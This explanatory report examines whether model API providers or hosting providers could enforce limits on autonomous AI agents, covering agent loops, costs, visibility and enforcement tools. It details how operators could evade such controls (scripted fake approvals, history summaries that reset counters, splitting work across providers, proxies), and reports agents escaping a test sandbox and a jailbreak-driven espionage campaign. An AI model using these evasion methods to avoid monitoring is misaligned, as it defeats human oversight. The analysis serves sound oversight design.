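# Model API Providers and Hosting Providers as Control Points for AI Agents

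## What does an agent loop need in order to run?

An AI agent is software that works toward a goal over many steps, with a trained model producing each step. People use agents to write and test code, search the web and operate other programs, sometimes for days at a time. Most agents have two parts, a scaffold and a model, which often run in different places. The scaffold is an ordinary program that holds the agent's memory and carries out its actions, and it can run on almost any computer. The model usually runs in a data center and is controlled by a model API provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells access to its models over the internet. If the scaffold runs on a rented computer, the company that rents it out is called the hosting provider.

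The split between model API providers and hosting providers matters to anyone who wants to limit what agents may do without human approval. Either kind of company might enforce such a limit, called an autonomy restriction, because each is a possible control point. A control point is a company that an agent's activity must pass through, and which can therefore watch or stop that activity. How well each kind of company would work as a control point depends first on what an agent needs from it.

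### One turn of the loop

The agent loop is the cycle in which the scaffold sends the model the situation so far, receives an action, carries it out and sends back the result. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, is a convenient example because its code is public. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how it handles a user's small request to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the file that describes a piece of software to newcomers.

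Codex first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive, on the user's own machine. The context includes standing instructions, a list of available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and any others the user has added), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. Codex sends all this to OpenAI in a single web request.

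OpenAI's servers put the pieces in order, add OpenAI's own system message and convert the text into tokens, the word fragments that models work with. The model then runs, a step called inference, and produces new tokens. These form either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to do something. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a one-line command to print the README.

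Codex executes that command, again on the user's machine. It appends the tool call and the command's output to the context, sends the full context back to OpenAI, and receives the next tool call. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The model only takes in text and produces text. The scaffold executes every command the agent runs on the user's machine, including those that read or change files. Some tools, most commonly web search, run on the provider's servers instead. The scaffold also depends on the model, because without a reply it has no next command to execute.

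Codex keeps the memory on the user's side as well. OpenAI has an option to store the previous exchange on its servers, but Codex leaves it off, partly to support customers with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Each request therefore includes the full history. In principle, a user could stop the loop, copy the history to another computer and continue there, even with another company's model. That model could not read the earlier reasoning, however, because OpenAI returns it encrypted and holds the key.

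### What a run costs

Carrying the full history on every request adds up quickly. Suppose an agent starts with a context of 5,000 tokens, each turn of the loop (one model call and the action that follows) adds 1,000 more, and the job takes 200 turns. The first turn sends 5,000 tokens, the next 6,000, and the last 204,000. Total input comes to:

200 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (200 × 199 / 2) = 1,000,000 + 19,900,000 = 20.9 million tokens

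Only about 1% of that is new text. The rest is repetition, and it grows with the square of the number of turns.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, currently lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the ordinary input rate, the example costs $167. Hardly anyone would pay that, because providers offer prompt caching. Their servers store the computation for the unchanged beginning of the context, and customers pay much less to reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for these cache reads. Writing new text to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, which would be $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2. In the example, the agent writes 204,000 tokens to the cache once, for $2.04, and reads 20.696 million, for $4.14. This reduces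 the input bill from $167 to about $6. Output adds at most $8, even if the model wrote all the added tokens itself.

Caching does not quite remove the penalty for long runs. Bolin points out that with cache hits, computation grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square. But the bill still grows faster than the conversation, because Anthropic charges a little for every cached token on every turn. Doubling the example to 400 turns raises the cached input cost from about $6 to about $20.

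The computer that runs the scaffold costs very little by comparison. DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing* lists a server with 512 MiB of memory at $4 a month and one with 1 GiB at $6 a month, or about 0.9 cents an hour. Its German competitor Hetzner raised the price of an entry-level server by 38% in June 2026, but only to €5.49 a month (webhosting.today, 2026). A scaffold that mostly passes text back and forth should fit on a small server, though some jobs, such as compiling a large program, need a bigger one.

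A single cached run therefore costs about as much as a month of the $6 server, and an uncached run costs more than two years of it. An agent that did one such job a day would spend around $185 a month on cached input and $6 on the server. Dozens of hosting providers sell nearly identical servers at low prices. Most of the money goes to the model, which is also the only part that is hard to reproduce.

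### Four ways to arrange it

The same loop can be spread across machines in several ways, and the choice determines which companies are in a position to interfere.

| Arrangement | Scaffold runs on | Model runs on | Outside companies the loop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold on a laptop | The user's own machine | The model API provider's servers | Model API provider |
| Scaffold on a rented server | The hosting provider's machine | The model API provider's servers | Both |
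| Loop on the model company's servers | The model company's machines | The model company's machines | Model API provider |
| Open-weight model | Any machine | Rented or owned GPUs | A GPU hosting provider, or none |

In the simplest case, Codex runs on a laptop without a hosting provider, so a rule that only hosting providers enforced would not cover it. The drawback of this setup is that the agent stops when the laptop is closed.

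Moving the scaffold to a rented server solves that problem without changing the traffic to the model or the token bill. The main other change is that the hosting provider can switch the machine off, but the user can keep a copy of the scaffold and its history and rent a replacement machine for a few dollars.

Some model companies will run the whole loop themselves. Anthropic's version is called Claude Managed Agents, and it costs $0.08 for each hour that a session is running, on top of the usual token prices. That is about nine times the hourly rate of the $6 server, but still small compared with the cost of the tokens. Anthropic doesn't charge the hourly fee while the agent waits for a person to confirm a tool call. Because one company holds the memory, executes the actions and runs the model, the customer has little to tamper with.

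The last arrangement replaces the model API provider with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. For large models, that means a set of graphics processors, or GPUs. The scaffold barely has to change. Bolin explains that the address Codex sends its requests to is configurable, and that any server that follows the same request format will work. The user gets a somewhat less capable model than the best closed ones and has to pay for the GPUs. The only outside company left is the hosting provider that rents out the GPUs, and a user who owns them doesn't need one.

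Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The owners of these platforms rent out ordinary servers too, so one company may supply both the model and the server that runs the agent's loop.

### Why restrict autonomy?

An autonomy restriction might require a person's approval before certain actions, such as spending money or deleting data. It could also limit the number of hours or turns an agent can run before somebody must renew its permission. Or it might ban some actions entirely, such as renting more computers or copying the agent's own software to another machine.

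Scaffolds already contain restrictions like these. Codex has a sandbox that confines the commands it runs, and settings for when it must ask the user. But the user can loosen both, and the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools that the user adds have to supply their own safeguards. A rule meant to bind users who don't want to follow it needs an enforcer outside the user's machine.

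*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for such rules. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it selects between branches that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model picks a function and its inputs. At the fourth, the multi-step agent, the model also determines whether the loop continues. At the fifth, the fully autonomous agent writes and executes new code beyond any constraints set in advance. At the four lower levels, people decide at least which functions exist.

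Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. Some benefits grow because a more autonomous assistant can do more kinds of work with less guidance. The risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, because an agent that can write its own code can get around barriers its developers thought sufficient, and small errors can compound over many steps. They found "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in the final step to full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking exposed the error.

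The paper by Mitchell and colleagues argues from concepts, existing literature and product marketing. It does not count how often agents at each level cause harm, and the missile warning system it cites was not an agent in the modern sense. The top of its scale is closer to everyday practice than the title suggests. A coding agent with a shell routinely writes and runs new code, and it stays below full autonomy largely because of its sandbox, which is a setting. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable override systems, clear boundaries on what agents may do and ways to verify that agents stay within them, but they do not say who should operate the override.

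In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's chief executive discussed the incident that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed the same day that the industry should slow its pace. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the AI companies and coordinating a limit on the speed of progress. His essay therefore supports concern about autonomous agents but does not settle where restrictions on customers' agents belong.

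Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, said one way an agent might begin to spread is by finding a cloud computing company and running on hardware that its developer does not control. "They can't unplug you," he said in an Associated Press story that Hürriyet Daily News published as *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*.

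Some experts doubt this account. In the same story, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the OpenAI agents did what their training had rewarded and that the sandboxes were extremely lax. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the idea of a model reappearing elsewhere after each shutdown "completely unrealistic", because today's strongest models need massive data centers to run. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), objected to the word "rogue" because using it treats software as a person, which he considered unhelpful.

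Misra's criticism is a good reason to build better sandboxes, but it does little to weaken the case for an outside limit, which would be meant partly for careless operators. Thickstun's point matters more here. Copying a scaffold to a thousand machines is easy, but if every copy still calls a model in one company's data center, that company can stop them all by refusing their requests. Copying the model as well would put an agent beyond the company's reach, but this is hard to do with the strongest models. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that agents would spread uncontrollably, and also a reason to think that model API providers could be effective control points. This argument applies less well to smaller models, which need far less hardware.

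### Four tests for a control point

A rule might, for example, bar any agent from working for more than eight hours unless a person renews its permission. Whether a given company could enforce that rule depends on four things.

Visibility is what the company can observe. To apply the rule, the company would have to detect that an agent loop is running, recognize it as the same loop that was running eight hours earlier, and know whether a person renewed the permission. Renewal is hard to verify because a label marking text as coming from the user does not by itself prove that a person typed it. Codex, for example, applies that label to some text it generates automatically, such as the name of the current folder.

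Leverage is what the company can do about a breach and how precisely it can do it. Refusing the next model call, suspending an account and switching off a server all stop an agent, but they disrupt the customer's other work to different degrees. Even a precise rule can cost money. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if the agent in the 200-turn example waits longer than that for an approval at the halfway point, it has to write about 104,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs roughly a dollar.

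Market coverage is the share of agents that use the services of the companies a rule applies to. A restriction on hosting providers does not affect any agent whose scaffold runs on a laptop, and a restriction on model API providers does not affect any agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware.

Exposure to substitution is how easily an operator can move the agent to a service that lacks the restriction. An operator can move a scaffold by copying its files to another cheap server. Changing the model can be as simple as editing one setting, but the new model may be worse at the job. Substitution also reduces coverage. A stricter restriction gives more operators a reason to leave, so a company's market share before the restriction takes effect overstates the share of agents it will reach afterward.

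## How much of an agent loop can each provider see?

A model API provider can read everything its model receives as input, which covers most of what happens in an agent loop. A hosting provider can usually tell only who rents a machine, how heavily the machine is used and which addresses it exchanges encrypted data with. Neither provider can directly observe whether a person is supervising the agent, though many autonomy restrictions depend on this.

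### What arrives with each request

Every request to a model API includes a key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The provider therefore knows whom to bill, as well as when the request arrived and from which network address. The request body contains the full context, from the standing instructions and tool definitions to the latest tool result. OpenAI can also read the model's encrypted reasoning, which the customer can't.

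Because each request includes the history, a provider can learn a lot about a loop without storing anything. In the 200-turn job, the request at turn 150 contains the 149 earlier tool calls, and the provider's software could count how many followed the last user message. A long chain of tool calls with no new user message is an obvious sign of an unattended loop. The instructions can be an even clearer sign if the scaffold's developer has told the model to keep working because nobody is available to answer questions.

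Timing can also rule out step-by-step human approval. If the model asks to print a file and the result comes back a tenth of a second later, nobody had time to read and approve the command. A one-minute gap can't confirm approval, because a person might have been thinking, the command might have been slow, or the scaffold might have waited.

Activity at all hours is a weaker sign, because one account may serve employees in several time zones or thousands of customers of another company's product. Heavy use is also a weak sign. In a study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

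An operator who wants an agent to look supervised can tamper with most of these signs. For example, a script could insert "please continue" as a user message every 20 steps. Ordinary engineering can also make the count of consecutive tool calls misleading. Many scaffolds replace older steps with a summary when a history gets too long, so the chain of tool calls appears to start over. An agent that hands subtasks to other agents gives each of them a fresh history.

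In those cases, the provider has to work out which requests belong to the same loop. Prompt caching offers a partial clue, because the provider's servers must detect when a new request begins with the same text as a recent one. But the match fails if the scaffold rewrites the conversation history or pauses for longer than the cache lasts.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use, and on data from Claude Code. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it makes both the scaffold and the model.

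The researchers measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. One such stretch can include many turns of the agent loop. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many of the new ones had smaller jobs.

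An eight-hour limit would have affected almost none of those stretches. But the sample covers only interactive sessions, not the scheduled and fully automated jobs that such a limit would mostly affect. It also predates Anthropic's Fable models.

At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. In the other 91% of stretches, experienced users may have been watching and seen no reason to step in, or they may not have been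 watching at all.

For the public API, the researchers had Claude read each tool call with its surrounding instructions and history, and judge whether a person seemed to be involved. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data themselves. Claude estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement 87% of the time, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

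Anthropic's validation found that Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that no human was involved, but sometimes identified a human where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a person may review an agent's work later, outside the API traffic. So 73% is a fair estimate of how often the text appears to include a person, but a much less reliable estimate of how often a person was actually supervising.

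The study's other limits matter even more for enforcement. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way" to group independent API requests into sessions, so it analyzed tool calls one at a time. This worked well enough to describe how customers use agents, but an eight-hour rule applies to a loop, and the researchers could time loops only in Anthropic's own product. The limitation comes partly from the study's method. Each request carries much of its own history, so a company that set out to follow loops could probably do better, though Anthropic said the industry still had to develop the necessary methods.

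### How long one detection took

A 2025 espionage campaign gives some idea of how quickly a provider notices an agent whose operators are hiding what it does. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, succeeding in a handful of cases.

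The attackers built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its defenses. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

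Anthropic saw two signs of automation in the traffic. At the peak, requests often arrived several times a second, faster than any person could work. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as confirmation that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Neither sign is unique to attackers. The ordinary 200-turn job sends at least 100 tokens for every token the model writes, because the scaffold resends the history each turn.

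The time of day would have been a misleading guide to how automated the campaign was. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that the operators followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The campaign was mostly automated, but it presumably kept these hours because people had to start it and approve its next steps.

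According to Graham's written statement, Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Its automated defenses include classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "possible cyberattack", and pattern-matching rules like those security companies use to find malware. One of these defenses triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Some accounts may therefore have kept working for more than three weeks after the first attack.

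Two weeks is 42 times as long as an eight-hour limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had to recognize an intention that the attackers were concealing, while enforcing a time limit mainly requires measuring time. But the attackers also worked in a way that would get around a time limit. They spread the work over many accounts, each running separate instances of the model on part of the job, and used their own software to keep track of the overall attack. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the length of a run was a useful but slow signal. Anthropic said afterward that it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

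### What stays outside the model provider's view

Approval usually happens on the customer's machine. When a coding agent asks whether it may delete a folder, the question appears on the user's screen, and the next request to the model typically contains only the result of the command. That request can be the same whether a person clicked "approve", a script clicked it, or a setting skipped the question. Codex's note about its approval settings doesn't reliably show which of these happened, because users can modify the scaffold that writes the note.

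The provider also depends on the scaffold to learn what an action did. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, even the tools that Anthropic defines for running shell commands, editing files, controlling a computer and storing memories run in the customer's environment. A scaffold could falsely report that a payment failed, or it might be running a test in which no payment was possible. In its autonomy study, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security evaluations. Anthropic can observe web searches and code execution directly when they run on its servers.

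Finally, a scaffold can divide a job between providers. It might send planning to one company's model and coding to another's, or switch providers every few hours and pass along only a short summary of the work. An agent that spent five hours with each of two providers would run for ten hours without reaching either company's eight-hour limit. To detect this, the providers would have to share information about customers who had not obviously done anything wrong.

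### What the provider may keep and review

A provider can count the tool calls inside one request without storing anything, but it must store some data to recognize that a loop has been running since the morning. Zero data retention limits what it can store.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic's servers still process the full text, so automated checks can run on every request. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. If its systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years. Nobody at Anthropic can later read what the agent did in sessions that weren't flagged.

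In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The rule applies even when customers buy the models through a cloud company, though on some of those platforms the cloud company holds the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

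Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept, and OpenAI offered an alternative in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across related interactions while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer held. OpenAI would learn the category and severity of an alert but would not get the text. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop as one of the risks that call for checking across interactions.

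Anthropic followed on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available later in the fall, and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

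Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen the customer's key, but much less so for enforcing an autonomy restriction, because the customer may be the one breaking the rule. OpenAI's design is better suited to enforcing such restrictions because OpenAI receives a signal it can act on. But if the customer disputed the signal, OpenAI could not examine the evidence unless the customer shared it.

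A provider might be able to enforce a time limit without storing conversations. It could compute a hash of the opening of each loop's history, which is a short code that stands for the text without revealing it, and store the hash with the time it first appeared. Anthropic's cache diagnostics feature, which helps customers with caching, already keeps hashes and estimated token counts briefly to compare one request with the next. Zero-retention customers can use it. A scaffold could defeat a timer built the same way by changing its opening text, but the timer could be enough for customers who aren't trying to evade the limit.

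Even when a provider stores conversations, privacy rules affect what it learns from them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies millions of conversations without having staff read them. A model summarizes each conversation and extracts features such as its topic, while ordinary software counts the turns. Similar conversations are then grouped, and a model writes a title and description for each group. To protect privacy, before analysts see the descriptions, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

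In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio identified their categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

However, the privacy rules would hide the kind of agent that a regulator might worry about most, because one unusual loop does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and can trace results back to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing text for search-engine spam this way, even though no individual conversation broke its rules. These investigations include some API traffic but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero data retention.

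Anthropic also does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups, because a suspicious group may include innocent users. So Clio is a good way to discover what agents are doing and where a rule might be needed, but applying an eight-hour limit to a particular agent would require a different tool that follows individual accounts continuously.

### What a hosting provider records

A hosting provider knows who rents a machine, how they pay, and when the machine starts and stops. Large cloud companies also collect measurements from each machine. Amazon's CloudWatch, for example, reports a virtual server's processor use, disk activity and network traffic, every five minutes by default. It reports memory use only if the customer installs additional software. Customers can also turn on Amazon's VPC Flow Logs, which record the addresses at both ends of a connection, the amount of data and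 the time, but not the content.

Network destinations are the most informative of these records. A server that repeatedly contacts a model company's API is probably running something that uses a model. Encryption hides the requests, but the start of an encrypted connection often includes the API's domain name in readable form. The server may also have looked up that name through the host's own DNS service. If the operator sends the traffic through an intermediary, the host sees only the intermediary's address.

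Beyond that, the host has little evidence to work with. At about four bytes per token, the 20.9 million input tokens in the 200-turn example are roughly 84 MB of encrypted upload, about the same as a couple of minutes of high-definition video. Over eight hours, that averages 3 kilobytes a second. The processor would also be nearly idle. If the scaffold needs half a second of processor time per turn, the whole job uses 100 seconds, or about 0.3% of one core over those eight hours.

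A determined host might still recognize the loop by how steadily its requests grow. The first is about 20 kilobytes, each later one is about 4 kilobytes larger than the one before, and the last is over 800. Few other programs would produce this pattern, though a long chat between a person and a model would, usually more slowly. The pattern is also easily obscured. Compression changes the sizes, and a scaffold running several agents at once mixes their requests together. If the model company kept the history on its own servers, the requests would no longer grow this way, because the scaffold would have to upload only the new text, about 0.8 MB for the entire job.

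The host has one way around the encryption. The scaffold has to hold the readable text in memory while it works, and whoever controls the physical machine could in principle read that memory or copy the disk. Cloud companies have deliberately made this harder. Amazon says Nitro, the system that runs its virtual servers, gives its staff no way to read a customer's memory.

Confidential computing goes further by having the processor encrypt the machine's memory with keys that the host's software cannot obtain. The customer can check remotely that this protection is on before sending any secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out such machines. Researchers have broken particular versions, in some cases with physical access to the hardware, but in normal operation the protection hides the scaffold's code, its stored history and every action it takes. The host can still see the customer's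 identity, the network destinations and the amount of traffic.

A host whose GPUs run the model can notice the workload more easily than a host that runs only the scaffold. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 GB of GPU memory before it processes any text, so the customer has to rent expensive, distinctive machines. If the model wrote all of the roughly 200,000 added tokens in the example at 50 tokens a second, it would also keep the GPUs busy for more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds of work for the scaffold's processor.

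Such a host can make a good guess that a customer is running a large model. It can't easily guess what the model is for, because a chatbot, a translation service and an agent all use GPUs in much the same way, and one server often handles many users at once. Confidential computing is available for some GPUs too. A host that loads the model itself and sells access to it becomes a model API provider and can read the requests.

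### Can either company tell whether a person is supervising?

The hosting provider generally can't tell whether a person is supervising an agent. It might notice a login to the server from an office network, but automated jobs also log in to servers, and a person can supervise an agent from a phone without connecting to the machine that runs it.

The model API provider can do better, mainly at detecting when one kind of supervision, human approval of each step, is absent. If 150 tool calls follow a single user message and the results come back in fractions of a second, no person approved each call. But this no longer distinguishes careless users from careful ones, because Anthropic's own default settings now produce runs without human approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval of each action with an automated check by default for users on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the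 default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and in Anthropic's tests it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

Anthropic's autonomy study argues against requiring people to approve every action and recommends asking instead whether they can monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right that hundreds of approval requests would teach people to click without reading. The form of supervision it recommends is the hardest to verify, because someone who watches an agent closely for eight hours without needing to interrupt it generates the same API traffic as someone who leaves the room.

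A company that runs both the model and the scaffold can see the most of an agent loop. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the session transcript until the customer deletes it, and the service can pause until it receives confirmation of a tool call. Anthropic can therefore record when a confirmation arrived and from which account, but it can't be sure that a person rather than a program sent it. When customers run the scaffold themselves, a provider could more realistically enforce a limit on something it can measure, such as tool calls since the last user message, than a requirement that somebody be paying attention.

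## How far can a model API provider restrict an agent?

A model API provider can stop an agent by refusing its next request. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to its two newest models within hours. It is much harder for a provider to control how independently an agent works while still serving it. Providers already use most of the measures they would need, such as token limits and account bans, but they use them to save capacity, prevent cyberattacks or charge for heavy use.

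### Limits on calls, tokens and spending

The mildest restriction is a usage cap. The provider counts an account's requests, tokens or spending and returns an error once the account reaches the cap. A per-minute cap only slows an agent down, because the scaffold can wait and try again. A daily or monthly cap stops the agent until the period ends or the customer buys more usage.

These caps are routine. In April 2026, GitHub tightened them for Copilot, its coding assistant, which offers models from several companies. GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) attributes the change to a rise in "high concurrency and intense usage", which it acknowledges could come from legitimate work.

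A cap is a poor way to restrict autonomy because it measures consumption. If a provider allowed each customer 5 million input tokens a day, the 200-turn job described earlier would hit the limit after 95 turns, even if a person approved every step. But an operator could restart the loop every 20 turns with a short summary of the work so far. If the summary fits into the 5,000 tokens of starting context, each 20-turn stretch sends 290,000 tokens and the whole job sends 2.9 million. The agent could then finish unattended and stay under the cap.

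### Blocked tools and topics

A provider can switch off tools that run on its own servers, such as web search, but it can only stop the model from requesting tools in the customer's scaffold. Blocking such a tool by name achieves little, because the customer can rename it or have the agent use a shell, which can do almost anything a more specific tool can. To stop agents from renting servers, for example, the provider would have to read each command and recognize the ones that order a server.

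Providers already restrict models' responses on dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers can stop the model from responding when they find signs of a cyberattack. Because classifiers miss some attacks, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Since July 2026, the system has responded to a block by notifying the user and sending the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model.

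OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a second check for higher-risk cases. When a classifier suspects a violation, the system can pause the model's output while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If the larger model judges the output to be forbidden, the user never receives it.

Blocks like these are much more selective than a usage cap because the customer's other requests still go through, but they can cause problems for an agent in the middle of a job. OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error may arrive partway through a response. An agent that loses access to its model after deleting an old database but before restoring the new one could leave things worse than if it had finished.

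A provider can also weaken answers without telling anyone. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded responses to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Hidden limits are a particular problem for agents because neither the scaffold nor its operator can distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and the agent may base many later steps on it.

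Among autonomy restrictions, classifiers are best suited to enforcing bans on specific actions, such as renting computers or copying the agent's software to another machine. They are much less suited to enforcing a time limit, because a harmless request like printing a file looks the same in the first minute as in the ninth hour.

### Training the model to stop and ask

A provider can train its model to respond with a question at risky or unclear steps. In most scaffolds, a question ends the loop, so this works even in software the provider has never seen. Because the behavior is part of the model, the customer can't remove it by editing a settings file.

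Models already do this to some extent, as Claude does in Claude Code. Providers also train models to decline some work altogether. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the user disguises the purpose.

Training can be the most context-sensitive of the measures. A well-trained model might ask before deleting a company's customer records but not before deleting a temporary copy. But this depends on the model's judgment, which the provider can't guarantee in every case.

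The larger weakness is that the scaffold delivers the answer when the model asks for permission, so a script can reply "yes, go ahead" every time. A model trained to stop after a fixed number of steps would also lose count whenever the scaffold summarized its history. Training therefore helps customers who want their agents to ask, but it only weakly restricts those who don't.

### A required human confirmation

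Under a stricter rule, the provider would refuse to continue after, say, 50 tool calls until a person confirmed that the agent should go on. This rule is an illustration, not an existing proposal or product.

The provider would count the tool calls since the last confirmation. At the fiftieth, it would return an error and a random one-time code instead of the model's next action. The operator would open the provider's app on a phone, read a short description of the agent's recent work and approve it with a fingerprint. The phone would then sign the code with a secret key that never leaves the device. The provider would check the signature against a public key that the operator had registered, then reset the counter. The 200-turn job would need three confirmations, after turns 50, 100 and 150.

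The separate device matters because the scaffold writes everything else in the request. If the provider accepted the message "approved", or a field marked "human present", the scaffold could add it automatically. A password would not help, because the operator could store it where the scaffold can read it. A button on a web page is weak protection against an agent that can operate a browser. The provider would need evidence that the signing key is in hardware that requires a physical touch, since software can imitate a phone or a security key.

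Even then, the signature would prove only that somebody touched the device. That person might not have read the description, or might be a contractor paid to approve hundreds of agents a day.

The provider would also have to decide whether to count calls by loop, account or end user. An operator could evade a count for each loop by repeatedly starting new loops. A count for each account is harder to evade, but it would constantly interrupt a company whose product serves thousands of people. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each of their own users, which could support separate counts. But the company supplies the identifiers, so a dishonest company could evade the limit by inventing a new user every 49 calls.

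Waiting for approval need not add much to the token bill, because OpenAI keeps prompt caches for at least 30 minutes with GPT-5.6 and later models. The bigger drawback is that overnight jobs would stop until somebody was awake to give approval.

OpenAI currently leaves this kind of approval to its customers. Its guide tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each tool call before running it, pause high-risk changes for human approval, and block the action if no reviewer is available. The guide describes these checks as separate from the safeguards in the API. The customer's software runs the checks, so the customer can skip them.

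### Approving customers and suspending accounts

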